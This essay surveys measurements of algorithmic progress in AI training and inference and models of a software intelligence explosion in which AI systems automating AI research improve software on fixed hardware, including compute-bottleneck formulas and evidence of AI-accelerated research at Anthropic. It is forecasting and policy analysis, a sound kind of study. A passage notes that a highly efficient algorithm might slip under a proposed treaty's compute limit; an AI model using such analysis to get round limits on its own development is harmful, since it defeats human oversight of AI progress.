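The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and count the operations later methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet. They trained later image networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware only about 11 times better over the same seven years.

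Compute efficiency improved faster for translation and Go than for images. In 2017, the Transformer beat a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, and DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Zero a year after its release with an eighth of the compute. The annual gains were about 3.9-fold for translation and eightfold for Go, compared with 1.7-fold for images.

These may all be unusually good cases. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which compared how much hardware and algorithms had contributed to progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of solver. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small steps. But she called the figures optimistic, since people are more likely to notice and measure problems that improve quickly.

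### Fitting a trend to many models

Few people retrain a modern language model just to match an old one, so researchers also estimate progress from the models that developers happened to build. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted versions of the formula

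L = E + A / (N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β.

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and Y is the year. The researchers chose the values of A, B, g, h, α and β to fit the data. In the formula, better algorithms have the same effect as making the model and its training text larger by a fixed percentage every year.

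The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This uncertainty compounds: over ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 380 if it halved every 14 months, 33,000 if it halved every eight months, and 17 million if it halved every five months.

Much of the uncertainty arises because newer AI models were usually larger as well as better designed. When compute and algorithms improve together, a statistical model can easily misattribute gains from one to the other.

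### The current estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced this problem by first measuring how much compute helps when the algorithms stay the same. They began by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores and the formula

score = σ(a(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, a controls how quickly scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They then assumed that

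C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size, but Meta trained them with the same methods, so any difference in capability within a family should come from compute.

The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.4-fold.

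The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k. If extra compute helps little, better methods must explain more of the progress.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% range) | Time for algorithms to deliver a 2.5-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) | 7 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) | 8 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) | 4 months |
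| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold (1–50) | 6 months |

The low end of the full range corresponds to no algorithmic improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but had no good reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold a year when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

The last column compares better algorithms with better code. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress takes ln(2.5)/ln(6) years, or about six months, to save as much compute as perfect execution could save at 40% utilization. Even for Beam, which ran at 18% in training, perfect execution would save less compute than a year of algorithmic progress. Engineers can make that gain only once, whereas two years of algorithmic progress at this rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 36. The two gains multiply because estimates of algorithmic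 progress are based on operation counts, which leave out improvements like FlashAttention that make the same model run faster.

A rate of sixfold a year also means that a developer with next year's methods could match today's best model with a sixth of the compute. In that sense, AI chips always contain unused capacity. But nobody can use it until someone finds the methods, and sixfold a year is only about 16% a month. A sudden jump would require either many improvements at once or a single very large one.

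### Which improvements mattered

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where the gains came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. They used other people's estimates for improvements they could not test well.

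| Improvement | Reduction in training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for the size of each weight adjustment | Negligible | Experiment |
| Function that each artificial neuron applies to its total | Small | Experiment |
| Way of representing the order of words | Small | Experiment |
| Keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Under 2-fold | Experiment |
| Rule for adjusting the weights | Under 2-fold | Experiment |
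| Mixture of experts | About 2-fold | Earlier studies |
| Splitting text into better tokens | About 1.7-fold, very uncertain | Earlier studies |
| Better choice of training text | Up to 3-fold, very uncertain | Earlier studies |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold at 2023 scale | Calculation |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold at 2023 scale | Extrapolation from small experiments |

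The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from separate experiments predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute relative to an LSTM, but a small Transformer with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction. Including estimates for mixtures of experts, tokens and training text raised the total gain to about 76-fold, whereas the earlier trend for language models implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

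Scale explains most of the difference. Suppose the reducible part of a model's loss falls with compute C as m/C^s. Reaching a level ℓ then takes (m/ℓ)^(1/s) operations. If two designs have the same exponent s, the ratio of the compute they need is the same at every loss level. If the newer design has a larger s, its advantage grows as developers aim for a lower loss.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's exponent was larger than the LSTM's. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in their experiments and, by extrapolation, to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The smaller improvements since 2017 left the exponent almost unchanged, so they saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

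The estimated total gain was 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023. That is 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier trend. Better data, better tokens and many small improvements may account for the remaining gap, or the extrapolation may be wrong. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents would greatly change the estimate at 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. Parker Whitfill has separately argued that the earlier trend overstated the total by about a factor of ten because it did not fully distinguish the effects of better methods from those of larger models.

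Changing the balance between model size and training text produced a small, sudden gain from software. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase both equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the idea. The earlier advice had come partly from models too small to reveal the problem. The correction needed no new chips or difficult programming, and any lab could apply it to its next training run. But it reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold across most of the sizes developers were using, and nobody outside the labs knows how many had followed the old advice.

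### Why small and old machines gain less

All the algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 may have made training only about 20 times more efficient at 10^16 operations, about a fiftieth of the compute used to train AlexNet. Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement over ten years. So hardware may have improved more than algorithms for someone with a very small compute budget, even though algorithms improved much more for the largest developers.

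Old chips therefore had less unused potential than the headline rates imply. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards performed about a trillion useful operations a second when they trained AlexNet. At that speed, they would have needed about 400 years to perform the 1.3 × 10^22 operations at which the Transformer's advantage reaches 352-fold. The Transformer's design would still have helped in 2012, but by a much smaller factor.

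The same reasoning applies to a government limit on the size of training runs. Analysts often assume that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year during a pause, but researchers estimated that rate while training runs were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if developers have enough training compute to use them, so a large algorithmic advance has little effect until developers have more compute.

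However, AI companies may not be overstating their own recent progress by much. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the company calculates a 3.3-fold gain. If it instead tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it finds that they need 10^25 operations to match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, which is a 2.5-fold gain without any growth in compute.

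The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect because they compared methods across eleven years, during which compute grew far more. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and asks the companies to publish the results. Until they do, the size of the correction for today's largest models is unknown.

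The choice of comparison can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Suppose developers train ever-larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, without improving the algorithm. Compared with an LSTM of the same loss, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

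### Better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better training text, since they count any fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was drawn from the whole web, with trained programs picking the most useful pages.

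With up to 10^19 operations per model, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction was about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate of sixfold a year for leading models. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have gotten most of the benefit of the new text with an old recipe.

Well-chosen training text partly offsets the disadvantage of small machines. It helps even small models, and perhaps helps them most, because they have little room for useless material. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which can absorb almost everything and may run short of text if developers discard too much. They also think their method undervalues better recipes, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. Many training methods break down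 when developers add more parameters and chips.

The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, even though its developers had followed the older advice on model size. The commenter found no obvious algorithmic reason for the difference. A likely cause is the collection of text that DeepMind had prepared itself.

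Estimates can also miss compute that they should count when it was used to produce training data. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The new model may then need fewer operations, but only because an older model already performed some of the computation. Partly for this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

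### The cost of running a model

These figures concern training, but the cost of inference matters more for Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which surplus hardware runs many copies of an AI. That cost has fallen much faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that prices for a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

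Smaller models explain much of this, because they need fewer operations per token. The $0.07 model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, had 8 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, but if it had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, the newer model needed 22 times fewer operations per token. Faster chips would account for perhaps another factor of two, if their speed per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year. That leaves a factor of about seven for better serving software, less precise arithmetic and lower profit margins.

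Only some of these changes free up computing power. If competition forces a company to halve its price, customers pay less but the chips produce no more text. Falling prices therefore overstate how many more copies of a model a fixed set of chips can run.

Developers get good results from small models partly by training them for much longer. According to Patel and Han, leading developers train a model of a given size on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model uses less compute each time it runs. This makes training look less efficient, since a larger model could have reached the same performance with fewer training operations. Estimates based only on training compute don't count the compute saved when the model runs.

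Reasoning models, by contrast, cost much more per answer because they write out long chains of thought first. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that this improved results as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have. A company with a fixed number of chips would gain a more capable system but could run fewer copies of it.

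Distillation adds a delay because a developer must train the large model before a small one can learn from it. Much of the fall in inference costs therefore comes after someone has reached a new level of capability. The first system to do something is usually expensive to run, but within a year or two the same chips can run many more copies of a system that does it equally well. This is a smaller version of the post-AGI overhang that some LessWrong readers described.

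### Different tests, different rates

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much the measured rate depends on the test. Both companies reported pretraining loss, which is the loss after a model's initial training on text and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it attempts tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives Anthropic's figures and discusses their weaknesses. Kaplan is now the company's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, lists figures for several OpenAI models, including their scores on a broad capability index that Anthropic calculates:

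| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models became much more capable between GPT-4o and o3, mostly through reinforcement learning, even though their pretraining loss barely improved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had the same loss as one another, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, an acceleration that began roughly when reasoning models appeared.

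In 2026 the mismatch reversed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, used OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of the company's own code. OpenAI's loss had been falling seven times faster since about February than it did from 2022 through 2025, but capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

One explanation involves an actual compute overhang. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and quickly trained larger models with computing power it already had. gw presents this as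 the simplest explanation to beat, not as established fact.

If the account is right, the gap lasted about two years and then closed within months, much faster than in the multicore cases. But in the meantime OpenAI was using its chips to improve its models by reinforcement learning, which also takes a great deal of compute. That may be why pretraining loss improved so much more than capability did.

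### Progress that needed compute of its own

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, rather than larger training runs, had driven most of Anthropic's recent capability gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* credited algorithms with slightly more than half of the progress up to 2025, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses 60% to 80%.

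However, a project can use a lot of compute even if its final training run is small. Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. If a company runs thousands of experiments to find a method that halves the compute needed for its final run, the usual estimates include the saving but not the compute used for the experiments.

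Researchers have had more computing power for those experiments every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the growth of training compute, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain why algorithmic progress has looked so regular. Researchers also need large experiments to find methods that work only at large scale. Such a method may look useless or even harmful in a small test, so a researcher without a large machine might discard it.

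All these estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when researchers' computing power was growing quickly. Nobody has yet observed how fast AI algorithms improve when the supply of chips stays fixed.

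## Models of how far software could go on fixed hardware

Without such an observation, researchers have to rely on models. Most of these describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs that do AI research improve their own software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. In Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, surplus hardware already exists when the first human-level AI is developed. In the newer models, the surplus keeps growing after that point because each software improvement lets the same chips do more research.

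### A feedback loop with diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic model for Forethought in March 2025. It begins when AI can do every task in AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find as the researchers use up the easy ones.

Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress continues but slows down. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and their total never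 exceeds 8 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient after 8 months, so some limit must stop the process first.

Eth and Davidson summarize this contest in one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, but software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months if the first doubling took a month, so progress that is going to fade could still be very fast for a year.

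Most of the available estimates of r come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. Eth and Davidson calculated it by dividing the median algorithm's improvement on large problems, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Nearly half the algorithms had barely improved, so a slightly different sample could have given a median near zero.

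Eth and Davidson estimated r for AI at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because researchers had more computing power every year. With fixed hardware, the number of experiments might stop growing. But better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

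Training new models takes months, which could also slow the loop. A company could avoid this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, the company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

### How much progress, and how quickly

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds a starting speed and an upper limit. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up only about 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 5.5 (30^0.5). Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by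 a further 2.8 (30^0.3), because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Surveys of AI researchers gave similar or higher figures, but Davidson and Houlden cautiously used a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

They also estimated r again, starting from image recognition and adjusting it step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
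| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Developers can also improve a model after its initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get a new scale of hardware with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final figure is barely above 1, and several of the steps are guesses. The first adjustment doubles r because Davidson and Houlden think that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. If it were equivalent to only one, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

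Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software can improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train. A common estimate is that a human brain uses 10^24 operations to learn up to the age of about 30. The gap is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which they widen to a range of two to six because both numbers are uncertain.

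They then ask how much better than human learning an ideal learner could be:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Time spent only on relevant subjects | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3- to 10-fold |
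| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination among many copies | 3- to 10-fold |

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter to the brain, with each connection between brain cells counted as a parameter. A person has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. By that rule, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it takes in, though nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains.

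Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Growth in training compute and better algorithms have recently added about one order of magnitude a year between them, so the total would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They concede that nobody has documented a software gain anywhere near this size. The largest gain Epoch AI has reported is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2.

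The assumption of 10^28 operations now looks high. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a model trained with about 10^26 operations could automate research, its training would be only about 100 times less efficient than human learning, leaving two fewer orders of magnitude to gain than the original assumption implies.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values drawn from their ranges:

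| Progress at the recent overall rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results. They think progress 30 times as fast would need a completely new approach to AI. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

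### The compute bottleneck

The main objection is that AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and fixed hardware limits how many they can run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, puts this objection into a formula that economists use for production:

R = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

R is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α is the importance of compute, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, R then approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even unlimited research labour could make progress only 32 times as fast as today.

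With ρ = −1 and K fixed at 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Compute corresponds to the sequential work, and adding researchers to adding cores.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate assumes that ρ is zero. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that with that value, a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

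Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. The economic studies cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, while the models must cover changes of a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize to use whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize research within weeks. Researchers could also concentrate on methods that need few large experiments, such as better ways of prompting a finished model.

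The most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Critics could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that the number of those would stay fixed. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

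That last argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers could run far more small and medium-sized experiments over the same decade, and these may have sustained progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gains came from methods that work best at large scale, which small experiments can miss.

Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute slows progress only slightly at first, but much more once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would within a year match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. The 60% estimate is higher mainly because it concerns a much smaller gain, equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase.

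### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticizes a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require extremely fast growth for a long time, and Thorstad thinks defenders of the claim have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual prediction. Rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to the history of the world's population, and on that curve the population became infinite in 2026.

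Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by doing far more research, because each unit of effort achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

Eth and Davidson's model already includes diminishing returns, which stop an explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. The history of chips suggests that they need not be that steep, since Davidson has estimated r for computer hardware at about 7 even though its researchers became much less productive. Thorstad's examples therefore do not refute the model, but they are a good reason to doubt that r would stay above 1 while software improved by many orders of magnitude. A few years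 of image recognition data can't settle whether it would.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the model. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Thorstad's point about physical limits applies mainly to making better chips, which the fixed-hardware models leave out.

Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings. However, the Elo scale used for those ratings is logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially therefore depends on how we measure it.

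### A different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a larger and more sudden gain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that someone will probably discover a new kind of learning algorithm that needs far less compute than today's language models. His evidence is that people invented science and industry without earlier examples to imitate, and that evolution could not have prepared them for rocket engineering. He concludes that the brain, especially its cortex, uses a powerful general learning method that AI researchers have not yet found.

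If such a method took 10^24 operations, as in Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a person, Reflection's cluster could perform them in about a week. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so even a strict limit on compute might not stop a run that used this method.

Byrnes also expects little warning. Because language models imitate human writing, they were useful long before they matched people. An AI that had to work everything out for itself might look unimpressive until shortly before it overtook people.

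An obvious objection is that someone should have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that long delays are rare when an invention would be very profitable, but cites a few, such as wheels on suitcases. The small amount of compute needed for training also strengthens the objection. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train in 2022, so large companies have been able to run full-size tests of a brain-like algorithm for years. A lack of compute therefore can't explain the delay, though the companies may not have known what to test.

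The count of 10^24 operations for the brain also excludes evolution, which shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. Davidson and Houlden note that evolution developed the brain's "hardware" and "software" together, whereas a new algorithm would have to run on chips designed for something else.

Language models might also reach the same level first, or discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes's breakthrough would then be one large step in the kind of process Eth and Davidson describe.

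### Two forecasts from the past

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Andy Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment. Jones thought GPT-3 would prompt large companies to start projects 100 times its size, perhaps for $1 billion or more, on a timescale of months.

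| Model | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 | Time after Jones's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 21 months |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) | About 70 | 32 months |
| Gemini Ultra | About 5 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) | About 160 | 41 months |

Jones was right that companies would pay for models 100 times larger, but building those models took about three years. At 4.4-fold growth a year, the average Epoch AI found for leading models, a hundredfold increase would have taken about as long. The money was available in 2020, so the delay must have had other causes, such as the time needed to buy chips, learn to use them together, and persuade executives that the larger models were worth building.

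The other forecast concerns how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the LessWrong user devrandom considered a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 24,000 H100s. If each chip could generate a total of 2,000 tokens a second across many users, and each copy needed 40 tokens a second, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies (24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40) as soon as training ended.

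A different method gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes about two, so a cluster that used its chips equally well for both could generate three tokens in the time it takes to train on one. Reflection's cluster trained Beam on about 12.6 million tokens a second, so it could generate about 38 million a second, enough to run 940,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each.

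However, the copies' KV caches also have to fit in memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes. About 500 gigabytes remain for the caches after a 70-billion-parameter model is loaded in 8 bits and some space is set aside for other uses. If the model has Llama 3's design, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token in 16 bits.

| Limit on the number of copies, at 40 tokens a second each | Copies |
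|---|---|
| devrandom's original assumptions | 1,200,000 |
| Reflection's cluster running Beam, limited only by arithmetic | 940,000 |
| devrandom's cluster, with 8,000 tokens of text in memory per copy | 570,000 |
| devrandom's cluster, with 100,000 tokens per copy | 45,000 |

Devrandom's figure was about right for short tasks but perhaps 25 times too high for the long tasks that research involves. Newer chips have more memory and many newer models need smaller caches, both of which narrow the difference. The earlier guess that GPT-4's training cluster could run about 1,250 copies was much too low because it assumed that eight GPUs could serve only one copy at a time.

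A copy also may not do as much work as one researcher. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AIs to match human experts may have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, 940,000 copies would do the work of 940 experts. That would still be a large addition to any company's research staff, and the equivalent number of experts would grow as software improved.

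### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Companies now use AI for much of their own research, so parts of these models can be compared with events. The evaluation group METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica summarizes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

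The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the estimation method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The shift to reasoning models could explain part of the acceleration, since Epoch AI found that they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes about eight months after Anthropic released its first reasoning model, so the shift probably does not explain all of it.

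Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to grow to double the pace of AI progress. Better software is only one source of progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better software. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour would have to grow four- to ninefold (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

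These figures fit Davidson and Houlden's assumption that even a large increase in labour speeds up progress only modestly, but they provide almost no evidence about how severe the compute bottleneck will become. In the production formula, ten times the labour raises the pace of progress 3.2-fold if ρ is 0 and 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish between the two. Only the most pessimistic values of ρ look doubtful, such as −1, at which software could never improve more than twice as fast as before unless compute also grew.

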